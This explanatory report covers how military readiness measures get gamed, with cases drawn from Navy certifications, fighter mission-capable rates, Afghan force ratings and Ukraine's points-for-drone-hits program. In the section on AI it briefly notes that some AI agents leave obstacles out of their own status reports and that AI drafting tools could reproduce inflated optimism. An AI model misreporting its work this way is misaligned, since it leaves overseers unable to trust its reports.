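Navy crews must earn and periodically renew certifications in areas such as seamanship and air defense. GAO told Congress that September that 37 percent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired as of June. More than two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. The share of certifications that had expired had grown more than fivefold since a GAO report in May 2015, which had warned that the Japan-based ships had no dedicated training periods in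 their schedules.

Here the Navy kept sending the ships to sea even though the records showed a worsening problem. Demand for the ships was high, and canceling a patrol had immediate consequences, while the harm from poor training might never come. Over time, people could start to see an expired certificate as a paperwork problem.

The lapses do not prove what caused the collisions, because certification is an imperfect measure of a crew's competence. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both accidents, concluded that the Navy's poor oversight of the *McCain* had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The certification data reflected a real weakness, though they could not have been used to predict which ship would have an accident.

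The Navy still has trouble knowing how well its ships are staffed. According to Maurer's 2025 testimony, its data rules count some junior sailors as filling jobs that require senior ones, which hides gaps in experience. The Navy also did not track how many sailors were assigned to a ship but unavailable because of illness or temporary work elsewhere. In a GAO survey, 63 percent of ships' executive officers, the second in command, said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had. In *Military Readiness*, Maurer (2026) reported that as of February the Navy had yet to act on the 11 recommendations GAO made in 2024 about Navy crew data.

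### The order for 80 percent

The best-known readiness measure for aircraft is the mission-capable rate, the share of time that an aircraft can perform at least one of its assigned missions. In September 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered the services to raise the rate to at least 80 percent within a year for the F-16, F/A-18, F-22 and F-35 fighter families.

The Navy announced in September 2019 that its F/A-18 Super Hornets had reached the target, after it overhauled how it managed repairs and spare parts. The Air Force missed the target with all three of its fighters. In the fiscal year that ended that month, its rates were about 73 percent for the F-16C, the most common F-16 model, 62 percent for the F-35A and 51 percent for the F-22, a fleet that Hurricane Michael had disrupted the previous October. The Pentagon did not renew the requirement for the next year.

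The order made some sense, because a fighter that cannot fly is useless and a firm deadline can get a bureaucracy to fix shortages it has tolerated for years. The Navy's improvement suggests that this happened. But the services could also raise the rate in ways that would not make more aircraft available for a war. For example, they could fly less, since parked aircraft break down less often, but their pilots would then get less practice.

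Another possibility depends on which aircraft a service counts. The Air Force bases its mission-capable rate on aircraft in the hands of its units, which leaves out those at depots for major repairs. It also calculates an availability rate for the entire fleet:

mission-capable rate = working aircraft ÷ aircraft held by units

availability rate = working aircraft ÷ all aircraft

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, 60 work, 30 are broken at their bases and 10 are at a depot. The mission-capable rate excludes aircraft at the depot, so it is 60 out of 90, or 67 percent. If the service sends 15 of the broken aircraft to wait at the depot, the rate rises to 60 out of 75, or 80 percent. The availability rate stays at 60 percent because the fleet has no more working aircraft than before, so a headquarters should look at both rates. There is no evidence that the Air Force moved aircraft this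 way to meet the order, and some broken aircraft do belong at a depot.

Comparing rates across services is even harder. Herrera notes that each service calculates the rate differently, so an Air Force F-35 squadron and a Navy one might report different rates even if their aircraft were in similar condition.

Depots have measurement problems too. Delays at the Air Force's three main repair complexes have grown considerably since 2019, and GAO concluded in May 2026 that the service needed to fix how it tracked them, according to Legis1. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2021) reports that the Navy replaced its count of days lost to late ship maintenance with a ratio of actual to planned time, where 1.0 means on schedule. The ratio is useful for comparing large and small jobs, but planners can improve it by scheduling more time for a job, without returning the ship any sooner. A 300-day repair scores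 1.5 against a 200-day plan and 1.0 against a 300-day plan.

The mission-capable rate also doesn't show how many of its missions an aircraft can perform. An F-35 that can fly patrols but cannot attack ground targets may still count as mission capable. The stricter "fully mission capable" rate covers only aircraft that can perform all their missions. For the Air Force's F-35As, that rate fell from 54 percent in 2021 to 36.2 percent in fiscal 2024 and then to 28.5 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. An order to reach 80 percent on the looser measure would give a squadron little reason to repair a faulty sensor on an aircraft that already counted as mission capable.

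The Pentagon pays incentive fees to the contractors that maintain much of the F-35 fleet. Scanlon (2026), in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, reported in June that GAO had urged the Pentagon to rethink those incentives and consider penalties for poor performance. GAO also wanted it to build a reliable system for tracking what it pays in fees and why. Without one, the Pentagon cannot easily tell whether it is paying for working aircraft or for something that is only correlated with them.

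### Resource ratings and mission ratings

GAO has also compared the C-level with commanders' judgments of whether their units could do their missions. It examined selected forces from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2019, a period when Congress was giving the services more money to restore readiness. The results, from a table that GAO published in April 2021, were:

| Forces | Resource rating (C-level) | Mission rating |
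|---|---|---|
| Ground | Increased | Increased |
| Sea | Decreased | Decreased |
| Air | Increased | Decreased |
| Space | Increased | Decreased |
| Cyber | Increased | Decreased |

Air, space and cyber units reported better resources while their commanders became less confident that the units could do the job. Both trends continued in air and space forces through fiscal 2021, according to Inside Defense's *GAO report offers mixed review force readiness*.

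Goodhart's law offers one explanation. The Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force had set targets of 66 to 80 percent for the share of their units rated C-1 or C-2, but no service had a target for mission ratings. Resource ratings rose in most areas while mission ratings mostly fell, as one would expect if units had worked on the first at the expense of the second. The Navy also fits the pattern. It had set its goal as a number of ships it could deploy rather than in C-levels, and the sea forces were the only ones whose resource ratings fell.

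There are other explanations, however. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a strategy centered on China and Russia, and a commander who had been confident about fighting insurgents might well have been less confident about fighting China. The mission rating would then have fallen because the mission had become harder. The Navy blamed its decline on a shortage of shipyard capacity, which would have hurt the Navy whatever its target was. Ground forces had resource targets too, and both of their ratings rose.

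The public table gives only the direction of each change, not its size, because the Pentagon classified the details. GAO also chose its units for their importance rather than at random. The data show that the two ratings can diverge for years, but not that targets caused the divergence.

A reader who saw only the C-levels would have been too optimistic about air, space and cyber forces, even though those ratings fell short of the services' own targets. GAO also said that reports from individual space units did not accurately convey the readiness of key capabilities.

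### The case for keeping the ratings

Without ratings, a general choosing between two battalions would probably rely on their commanders' reputations. The C-level at least makes the commander compare the unit with a written standard, and the lowest-grade rule draws attention to whatever is most likely to keep the unit from fighting. In 2011, Marine Corps officials told GAO that they deployed only units rated C-1 or C-2.

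The services have also begun to require more data to support the ratings. Until 2010, an Army commander could rate a unit's readiness for its current assignment by personal estimate, without supporting data. The Army then began to require figures for people and equipment, and the Marine Corps required figures for training as well. GAO found that these changes had made the information more objective and consistent. Units also have to draw much of their data from central databases, which makes numbers harder to invent, but the data can still be out of date. Nearly half of the 2,838 reports that Marine units submitted in the system's first months were late, though most of those were late by fewer than five days.

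Another argument for the ratings is that they often contain bad news. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003) found that fewer than half of 49 important aircraft models met their goals in fiscal 1998 to 2002. The Army's CH-47F Chinook helicopter missed its goal in every year from fiscal 2015 to 2024, and the Air Force's B-2 bomber met its goal in only four of those ten years. None of the Army's ground vehicle fleets met the goal in fiscal 2024 (Minadeo and Wilson, 2025, *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds*). If everyone were inflating the numbers as freely as some of Wong and Gerras's officers described, the services would not be reporting such a long run of failures.

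That argument has limits. A low rate is not necessarily honestly reported, because a service that wants more money for spare parts may benefit from one, even though a squadron commander would prefer a high rate. Mechanics also record the condition of each aircraft in detail, which makes falsifying a rate riskier than falsifying a training certificate. And a goal that a fleet misses for ten years may be a poor guide to what the fleet needs. GAO found in 2003 that goals varied widely even for aircraft of the same type, and that goals had changed for only 11 of the 49 models since 1998.

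### Software that predicts repairs

The services' main use of AI for readiness is predictive maintenance, in which a program searches sensor data and repair records for signs that a part is about to fail, so that mechanics can replace it before it grounds an aircraft. The Air Force's main tool is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA. C3 AI, which supplies its software, announced in May 2025 that the Air Force had raised the contract's ceiling from $100 million to $450 million.

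A larger contract shows that the Air Force wants the tool, but doesn't show whether the tool has improved readiness. In December 2022, GAO found that the services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and were not consistently measuring its results. The services had examples of failures that the software had caught, but these do not show whether a whole fleet spends more time ready to fly. Such tools could still be helping despite the declining F-35 figures, since shortages of parts and mechanics could outweigh any benefit.

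Much depends on how developers score the program. Suppose that 10 of 100 aircraft will soon have a pump fail. A cautious program flags six aircraft and is right about five. A more aggressive one flags 30 and catches nine of the ten failures. If the developers score programs on the share of failures caught, the second scores 90 percent and the first 50. But the second also has mechanics replace 21 pumps that weren't about to fail. That may be worth it if pumps are plentiful. If the base has only 15, the mechanics will run out halfway through the list, and may have put some in aircraft that didn't need them while others that did are still waiting.

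The program could instead optimize the mission-capable rate directly, which would take the shortage of pumps into account. It would then have the same target as a squadron commander under the 80 percent order. It might recommend doing quick repairs that make an aircraft count as mission capable and postponing slower ones that would make it fully capable.

A language model that drafts readiness reports could save officers hours of work and catch contradictions, such as a C-4 unit that answers "yes" without an explanation. But if it were trained on past reports, it would also learn to reproduce their optimism, and some AI agents already leave obstacles out of their own status reports. An officer who signs a fluent draft without checking it would be even further removed from the facts than one who ticks a box.

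Forecasts of future ratings have a similar weakness. The easiest way to test a program that makes them is to compare its forecast with the rating the unit later reports. The program would then learn to predict reports, including false ones. If it forecast that the captain's unit would report 90 percent of its vehicles ready, and the unit did so, the forecast would count as correct even though the captain expected them all to break down. To find out whether the vehicles worked, someone would have to give the unit a surprise order to drive them out of the gate.

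## Ratings of the Afghan security forces

The war in Afghanistan clearly tested the ratings that American and allied officers gave the Afghan army and police. Most readiness ratings never get such a test, because the expected war doesn't come. From 2002, the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to build forces that could defend Afghanistan on their own, chiefly against the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled the country until 2001. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, those forces collapsed and the Taliban took Kabul.

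Much of the public evidence about the ratings comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress created in 2008. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) identifies four successive rating systems:

| System | In use | Highest rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Milestone | 2005–2010 | CM1: mission capable, may need specified help | CM4: may manage parts of missions with support |
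| Commander's Unit Assessment Tool | 2010–2013 | "Independent with advisors" (from August 2011) | "Established" (from October 2010) |
| Regional status report | 2013–2015 | "Fully capable" | "Established" |
| Monthly assessment report | From 2015 | "Sustainable" | "In development" |

The rating systems differed in the inputs they emphasized, the levels of command they assessed and the thresholds they used, so an analyst could not follow one unit's progress from 2005 to 2021.

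Under the first system, foreign officers rated each Afghan battalion and police district about once a month. Some were mentors, who advised a unit, and others were partners, who also shared its territory and often fought beside it. They sent their ratings through regional commands to the coalition's headquarters in Kabul, and the Pentagon reported the totals to Congress.

Officers rated army units on personnel, equipment, training, supply and command. For the police, they filled in a checklist that included 156 yes-or-no questions, but 70 percent of its measures were counts of people, equipment and training. The Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, which replaced this system in April 2010, combined similar counts with written judgments of leadership and of how units performed on operations.

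### The 2010 audit

SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) was the first independent review of the Capability Milestone ratings. In March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units had the top rating, CM1. Officials had described CM1 units as capable of "independent operations", but the auditors found no sign that such units could keep operating alone.

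The army's personnel grade counted all soldiers assigned to a unit, including those who were absent. A battalion in the 205th Corps had places for 796 soldiers and 795 on its rolls, so it was graded CM1 for personnel. Only 469 were present, and a grade based on that number would have been CM3. Across army combat units, 74 percent of assigned soldiers were present for duty.

Equipment counts could mislead too. The top-rated police district of Bati Kot had ten vehicles but only three capable drivers. Mentors or partners at all 18 army and police units the auditors visited said the Afghan supply system did not work. Many units relied on foreign troops for repairs and supplies, so a unit could be well equipped but unable to keep itself equipped without their help.

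The auditors also followed ratings over a year. Of the 51 army units that had held CM1, the top rating, 20 fell at least one level, as did 22 of 31 police districts. Some of this may have been noise, since a unit with the top rating can only fall and different officers judged differently. By the end of the period, 11 of the 20 army units had regained the top rating, but only 4 of the 22 police districts had, which suggests that most of the police decline was real.

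A district could keep its rating after its mentors left. The police in Baghlan-e Jadid, a northern district, reached CM1 in August 2008 and "graduated" the following June, after which the coalition removed their mentors and stopped assessing them. Headquarters still listed the district as CM1 in March 2010. When the auditors asked to visit, one official told them that it was "overrun with insurgents", and another doubted the rating because most of the police lacked uniforms and basic training.

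SIGAR found that CM1 units were generally more capable than CM2 units, and so on down the scale. The ratings could therefore help a commander choose between two battalions, but they could not show whether the best battalions were good enough to fight alone.

### Changing the words

The coalition changed the categories of its new assessment tool four times in the tool's first 16 months. The highest rating was "effective with advisors" in April 2010, "independent" by July and "independent with advisors" by August 2011. The lowest rating changed from "ineffective" to "established" in October 2010. SIGAR concluded that the military had used its rating systems to create an illusion of progress.

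The new top rating arguably reflected the need for foreign help more accurately, but it was also easier to get. In *Afghanistan Security*, GAO testimony to Congress, Johnson and Pickup (2012) reported that the minimum for personnel and equipment had dropped from 85 to 75 percent of the authorized level. The coalition had also dropped some requirements for validating ratings. The Pentagon acknowledged that these changes partly explained the increase in top-rated units by April 2012.

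Even then, only 7 percent of army units and 9 percent of police units had the highest rating. Another 46 percent of army units were "effective with advisors". Read literally, these ratings described how units performed with foreign support, so officials had little basis for using them to predict how units would perform without it.

### Why the raters had reasons to report progress

A mentor who rated an Afghan battalion was partly rating his own work, so a poor final rating could look like his failure as well as the battalion's. As in Vietnam, tours were short, usually six to twelve months, and building a working relationship with Afghan officers could take three months.

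Senior officers had another reason to want good results, because the schedule for handing security over to Afghan forces depended on the condition of those forces, and better ratings supported the policy of leaving. According to SIGAR, pressure to show gains during the troop surge of 2009 to 2012 often led to selective or overly positive reporting. Officials who accepted the results faced the problem described in Blanken and Lepore's model, in which leaders cannot tell real progress from a score that someone had reason to raise.

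Afghan units, by contrast, had reason to avoid a CM1 rating. It meant fewer mentors for an army unit and eventually none for a police unit, and mentors brought protection, supplies, money and prestige. Even a unit that wanted to fight well could therefore prefer to stay at CM2. The team that checked army ratings reported that units feared a CM1 would mean "you're on your own".

Some inflated ratings came from the form itself rather than from optimistic officers. A police mentor in Kunduz complained to SIGAR auditors that the form indicated "a much higher level of competence than I am trying to report". Commanders could override the result, but many raters were too stretched to know a unit well. One team in Kabul kept submitting ratings even though it sometimes telephoned its police districts instead of visiting them.

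In December 2009, 44 percent of police assessments were missing, and headquarters sometimes carried old ratings forward for as long as four months. Errors could also make the police look worse. In some reports to Congress, the Pentagon listed unassessed units at the lowest level, CM4.

As foreign troops left, fewer people remained to rate Afghan units. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014) reported SIGAR's warning that the US military would have to rely on Afghan forces to rate themselves. Afghan officers knew their units better than visiting mentors did, but many also had more reason to hide problems.

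### Soldiers on paper

Some of the soldiers and police on the rolls did not exist, and commanders could collect pay for these "ghost soldiers". SIGAR estimated that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify. According to the American Security Project, SIGAR also found that Afghan records for September 30, 2010 gave conflicting totals for the police force, ranging from 111,774 to 125,218.

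A change of method in 2019 showed how much the total depended on who was counting. Officials stopped using the numbers that Afghan units reported and instead counted people enrolled in an electronic pay system. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the total fell from 314,242 to 272,465. South Asia Terrorism Portal's *ANDSF is at the lowest level it has been* explains that the new figure included only people whose identity had been confirmed biometrically, for example by fingerprint. Most of the drop of 41,777 probably resulted from the new method rather than a sudden loss of soldiers, though some of the missing names may have belonged to real people who had not yet enrolled.

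A fingerprint shows that a person exists, but not that he is at his post. Inspectors also found that the pay system's controls did not keep out fictitious records. By July 2021, American officials were again describing a force of more than 300,000. If only 74 percent had been present, as in army combat units in 2010, about 222,000 would have been on duty, though the true share in 2021 may have been quite different.

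### The measure of district control

The coalition also assessed whether the government or the insurgents had more control in each of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts. Its officers based their judgments on local government, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications. These assessments were more closely related to the purpose of the war than counts of trained soldiers were.

The government's share of districts fell from 72 percent in November 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point*. In November 2017, General John Nicholson, then the coalition's commander, called control of the population the "most telling" measure of success, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2019). He wanted the government to control 80 percent of the population by the end of 2019.

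Under his successor, the command stopped producing the assessment. It said the data were "of limited decision-making value", according to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019). The Pentagon added that the assessments were partly subjective and did not show progress toward the new priority, a negotiated end to the war. SIGAR agreed that they were subjective, but pointed out that in 2017 the command had said that making them more subjective was an improvement.

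The strategy did change, and a commander has no duty to keep collecting a number he doesn't use. But control of territory affects what each side can demand in negotiations, and this was the command's only unclassified measure that consistently tracked security on the ground. Dropping it removed a number that had embarrassed the coalition, although the public evidence does not prove that this was the motive.

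Continuing the assessment might not have given much warning of the speed of the collapse. The Long War Journal's own count of districts under Taliban control rose from 73 on April 14, 2021, to 221 on July 15, according to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2021). An accurate map in April would have shown where the government was weak, but not how many of its garrisons would give up within three months.

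### The test in 2021

In mid-July, Pentagon press secretary John Kirby said of the Afghan forces, "They have the advantage," according to the broadcaster VOA. About a month later, the Taliban completed an 11-day offensive that gave them control of almost the whole country. President Joe Biden said the Afghan military had collapsed, "sometimes without trying to fight," Task & Purpose reported. Other units did fight. In June, for example, the Taliban surrounded and killed 23 members of the Afghan special forces in the north.

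The 2021 collapse is a better test of officials' claims about the whole force than of any one unit's rating. The command had withheld most performance assessments from the public since October 2017, so outsiders could not compare a battalion's last rating with how it performed during the collapse.

SIGAR found that the ratings had missed leadership, cohesion, corruption and dependence on American support. Almost every unit depended on that support. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, then limited them after agreeing with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw. The Taliban had cut many roads, so Afghan troops relied on their own air force for supplies, but foreign contractors maintained much of its fleet. In June 2021, as the contractors left, readiness fell for five of the air force's seven aircraft types, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. Units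 complained that they were short of food, water and ammunition.

Morale suffered as well. Afghan soldiers had counted on American forces to prevent large defeats and to make the Afghan government pay them, and many saw the withdrawal agreement as abandonment. The Taliban also negotiated surrenders, and each surrender made further ones more likely.

Rating units one at a time could not reveal that kind of chain reaction. Suppose ten garrisons are equally strong. One commander will surrender as soon as the Americans leave, a second once one garrison has fallen, a third once two have, and so on. Then all ten surrender. But if the first commander waits until one other garrison has fallen, none surrender. The ratings would be almost the same in both cases.

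### Whether political decisions caused the collapse

Many people blame the collapse of the Afghan forces on the withdrawal rather than the ratings. In an interim report quoted by VOA, SIGAR itself called the decision by two US presidents to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. Afghan President Ashraf Ghani also kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists, and had no national security strategy for after the Americans left. More accurate ratings would not have changed the terms of the withdrawal agreement or made Ghani choose better commanders.

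The weakness was publicly known. SIGAR had published its criticisms in 2010, and forecasters did not expect the Afghan air force to be self-sufficient before 2030. A president who had decided to withdraw from Afghanistan could have read all of this and still gone ahead.

But the withdrawal does not excuse the ratings, because the coalition had built these forces to survive one. According to the interim finding, the Americans left while Afghan forces "remained unable to sustain themselves", and the final report concludes that the conditions for collapse had existed long before 2020. Poor measurement made it easier for officials to keep reporting progress without establishing whether the forces could fight alone, though it probably did not cause the collapse.

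The Pentagon and the State Department denied SIGAR access to their staff, so its account relied heavily on interviews, including some with former Afghan officials who had reason to blame Washington. The Pentagon disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions.

SIGAR's 2010 recommendations included counting soldiers who were present and independently checking top-rated police units. Those changes would have corrected some of the errors, but to measure how much Afghan units depended on its support, the coalition would have had to withdraw that support from some of them while it could still rescue them. Something close to that happened in early 2015, when the United States reduced its air support. Over the next six months, the Taliban launched coordinated attacks on important territory. According to the historian Carter Malkasian, whom SIGAR cites, Afghan forces retook what they had lost only with help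 from US Special Forces and an extension of American support.

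## Points for drone hits in Ukraine

Since August 2024, Ukraine's drone units have earned points for each Russian soldier or piece of equipment they hit, and they exchange the points for more drones. They have to prove each hit with video, whereas in Afghanistan a team could rate a police district after a telephone call. The program's official name is Army of Drones: Bonus, but soldiers and officials usually call it ePoints.

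A count of drone hits covers a large part of the war in Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022. By 2025, Ukrainian commanders attributed about 70 percent of Russian deaths and injuries to drones, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

### From a strike to a new drone

A typical claim starts when a crew flies a small attack drone into a Russian soldier. The drone's camera cuts out at impact or just before it, so a second drone has to film the result. The unit uploads the footage to DELTA, software that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and troop reports into one picture of the battlefield. Specialists at Brave1, a government defense technology agency, review it and award points, giving more for destroying a target than for only hitting it. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into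 a video game*.

The unit can then spend its points on Brave1 Market, an online store for drones, jamming equipment and ground robots, and the defense ministry pays the manufacturer. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025) gives some prices from June 2025. A basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera cost 4.5, and a Vampire, which carries up to 33 pounds of explosives, cost 43. That May, a leading brigade called Magyar's Birds hit about 6,500 targets, including 2,221 soldiers, and earned more than 25,000 points, which it traded for 600 Vampires.

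The store had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026, according to Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026). These deliveries supplement standard state supplies. About 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units took part by spring 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

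### What each hit is worth

Barker lists these values as of October 2025:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Russian soldier wounded | 8 |
| Russian soldier killed | 12 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 |
| Russian soldier captured alive with a drone's help | 120 |

The government now keeps the values secret, so some of these may be out of date.

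The points for killing an ordinary infantryman have changed the most. According to Barker, a kill earned 2 points at first, 6 from October 2024 and 12 from May 2025. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, dates the last increase to September 2025, but Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, already gave the value as 12 in June 2025.

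Shevko writes that the low starting value led some teams to chase armored vehicles while Russian infantry got dangerously close, and that the value went up to 6 after heated meetings between drone commanders and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. Russia then pulled vehicles back from the front and sent soldiers forward one, two or three at a time, which made the individual soldier a more important target.

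Changing the points for a kill changes which attacks are worth making. When killing a soldier earned 6 points, a crew could exchange them for four or five basic drones. A kill now earns 12 points, enough for nine drones, so a crew can use up nine on one soldier and roughly break even.

In March 2026 the defense ministry began to offer extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems, and in April it made a Russian drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. In the latest change, on December 4, it announced that short-range air defense units would earn five times as many points for a jet-powered attack drone as for a piston-engine one. Russia's monthly use of jet drones had grown from under 300 at the start of the year to more than 4,000, according to Ukrinform's *Росія у жовтні випустила по Україні 153 балістичні ракети* (2026). Ukraine shot down 2,688 of them in October,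 according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). If Russia launched 4,000 that month, about a third got past. A points table can be rewritten much faster than a procurement plan, but this change came after Russia's monthly use of jet drones had already grown more than tenfold.

### Where AI comes in

Human analysts check the videos. When the BBC visited the verification office in 2025, they were going through thousands of hits a day, and officials have not since said that software awards the points. AI plays a larger role in analyzing footage. A detection system called Avengers processes more than 100,000 battlefield video streams a month, according to Averre. A related platform, Avengers Labs, holds about five million labeled images, most of them from DELTA, and developers use them to train programs that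 recognize targets. Ukraine has given Britain and Denmark access to the platform.

AI also guides some of the drones. By October 2025, the government was offering units points specifically for destroying targets with AI guidance. But there is no public evidence that a program picks targets to maximize a unit's points, and ePoints does not produce target lists like the AI-generated ones used in Gaza and Iran.

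The points could still influence the AI indirectly, through the footage it learns from. Barker describes a crew that burned a log raft the Russians were using to cross rivers and earned no points, because rafts were not on the list. If crews stop filming such targets, a program trained on the footage will have few examples of them and may be worse at spotting them. This is an inference, and DELTA does record much more than the hits that earn points. Troops logged 1.8 million mission results in September 2026 alone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Ukraine reported only about two million drone hits for most of the year, so the large majority of those missions cannot have ended in a hit.

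### The aim of 50,000 losses a month

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had helped devise ePoints as digital minister, became defense minister in January 2026. On January 20 he said that Ukraine aimed to inflict up to 50,000 casualties a month, to make the war unsustainable for Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky explained the reasoning six days later in a speech to drone units, President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development* (2026). He said Russian losses should exceed the reinforcements Russia can send each month, which is the crossover point again, and called 50,000 the "optimal level" for making Russia weigh what it was fighting for. He also warned that losses could not be the only objective, and named disrupting Russian logistics and stopping Russian drones as others.

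Fedorov and Zelensky both gave a figure of 35,000 for December but described it differently. Protz reports in *Ukraine aims to inflict up to 50,000 casualties on Russia per month* that Fedorov said that "35,000 were killed" and that video confirmed every one. Zelensky called them "killed and badly wounded". By October the ministry was writing "killed or wounded", without "badly".

The difference between casualties and deaths matters because a wounded soldier may return to duty. Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* gives a rare breakdown. In October 2026 the program verified hits on more than 41,000 Russian soldiers, its highest monthly total, and nearly 24,000 of them died. At that ratio, 35,000 casualties would include about 20,500 deaths.

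The same confusion affects Standard 10, a quota that Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, proposed in May 2026. Buderatskyi (2026), in *Ukraine's drone commander proposes universal Standard 10 formula for UAV crews*, reports it as ten Russian soldiers killed per attack crew per month, against a current average of about three. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* gives the average of three as "confirmed enemy hits". If October's ratio is typical, a crew would have to hit about 17 soldiers to kill ten.

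Brovdi called the standard realistic because crews of the same type in his own forces averaged 15.2, and said a crew could manage ten in any sector of the front. That may be true of sectors where Russia is attacking. But his best crews may do well partly because they have better drones or face more Russians, and ordering other crews to hit ten would not give them either advantage.

Zelensky dismissed Fedorov on July 15 without giving a public reason (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). Sources of the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda blamed a dispute with Syrskyi over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities (Osmanqizi, 2026, *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine's Defense Minister*). Fedorov accused Syrskyi of blocking reforms (Kostezh and Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Dismissed Defense Minister Fedorov Accuses Syrsky of Blocking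 Reforms and Dividing Ukraine*). Dubenko (2026), in *Zelensky's Fedorov Ouster Raises Questions Amid 40-Day Campaign*, described protests across the country. None of these accounts links the dismissal to the casualty goal, which Ukraine had not reached in any month. ePoints continued after Fedorov's dismissal.

### More than twice the hits, about the same casualties

Ukraine's monthly count of drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, but the number of Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones changed much less. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) gives monthly totals ranging from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. It reports 27,829 casualties for the first 25 days of October, a pace that would give about 34,500 for the full month.

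| Month in 2026 | Drone hits | Casualties from drones | Casualties per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,800 | 29,572 | 28 |
| March | over 151,000 | 33,989 | 22 |
| October | 257,264 | about 34,500 (projected) | 13 |

Ukrinform's figure of 41,000 for October is higher, perhaps because the program had expanded to include snipers and other forces that don't fly drones. Even that figure would mean only 16 casualties per 100 hits.

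Part of the explanation is that crews now hit many Russian drones. The ministry counted 408,000 such hits between January 1 and October 22, roughly a fifth of all hits. Shooting down a drone may save a Ukrainian's life, but it doesn't add to Russian casualties. Still, interceptions probably don't account for most of the increase. The air force reported more than 43,000 small drones neutralized in October, along with more than 8,000 larger drones and missiles. Even if October's count of hits included all of these and January's included none, they would explain only about a third of the 151,000 extra hits. This estimate is rough because the air force's figures include targets that missiles and jamming brought down, while DELTA may include interceptions that the air force did not record.

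Better reporting could also raise the count without any change at the front. But 90 to 95 percent of fighting units had already joined by mid-2025, so new members can't have added much. New categories of target may have added more, since a unit has little reason to submit a video of something that earns no points. A hit does not have to destroy its target, so the count can include hits by several crews on the same truck.

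Russian soldiers may have become harder to find. They move in tiny groups, hide under greenery and wear coats that block thermal cameras. The ministry says it contracted for 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025, which would be four times as many, but the number of soldiers those drones can hit depends on how many Russia sends forward. Once crews find most of the soldiers who can be found, additional drones will mostly hit other things. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it an extremal failure if a commander kept valuing each new hit as much as the earlier ones.

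The season explains some of the monthly variation. The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to rise in fall and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. Drones caused about 900 casualties a day in June, the lowest rate of the year, and about 1,100 a day in September and October. But the rates in January and February were not much higher than in June, and the season cannot explain why hits more than doubled while casualties did not.

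The flat casualty figure is not necessarily a failure either. Zelensky had asked for strikes on logistics and more interceptions, and Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. The extra hits may be doing what both men wanted. To find out, an analyst would need a breakdown of October's hits by type of target and evidence of their effect on Russian supplies and attacks.

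### Whether Russia is losing soldiers faster than it recruits them

Brovdi and Fedorov said in the spring of 2026 that Russian losses had exceeded recruitment in every month since December. Whether the ministry's later figures support this claim depends on how many soldiers Russia recruits. In October 2025 Yuriy Fedorenko, commander of the Achilles drone regiment, put recruitment at about 25,000 a month. Trench Art's *Ukraine Drone Boss's Bloody New Goal* (2025) cites an estimate that Russia was deploying 35,000 soldiers a month, a number Brovdi had adopted as a target for his crews.

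Brovdi said that since the start of winter, drones had killed or incapacitated at least 8,776 more soldiers than Russia could replace, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* (2026). If that covers December through February, when officials reported about 90,800 casualties in total, his statement implies a third figure for Russian replacements of some 82,000 soldiers, or 27,300 a month.

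From January through September, Ukraine reported 273,911 casualties from drones. The table compares that total with each estimate.

| Russian recruits per month | Recruits in nine months | Drone casualties minus recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 225,000 | +49,000 |
| 27,300 | 246,000 | +28,000 |
| 35,000 | 315,000 | −41,000 |

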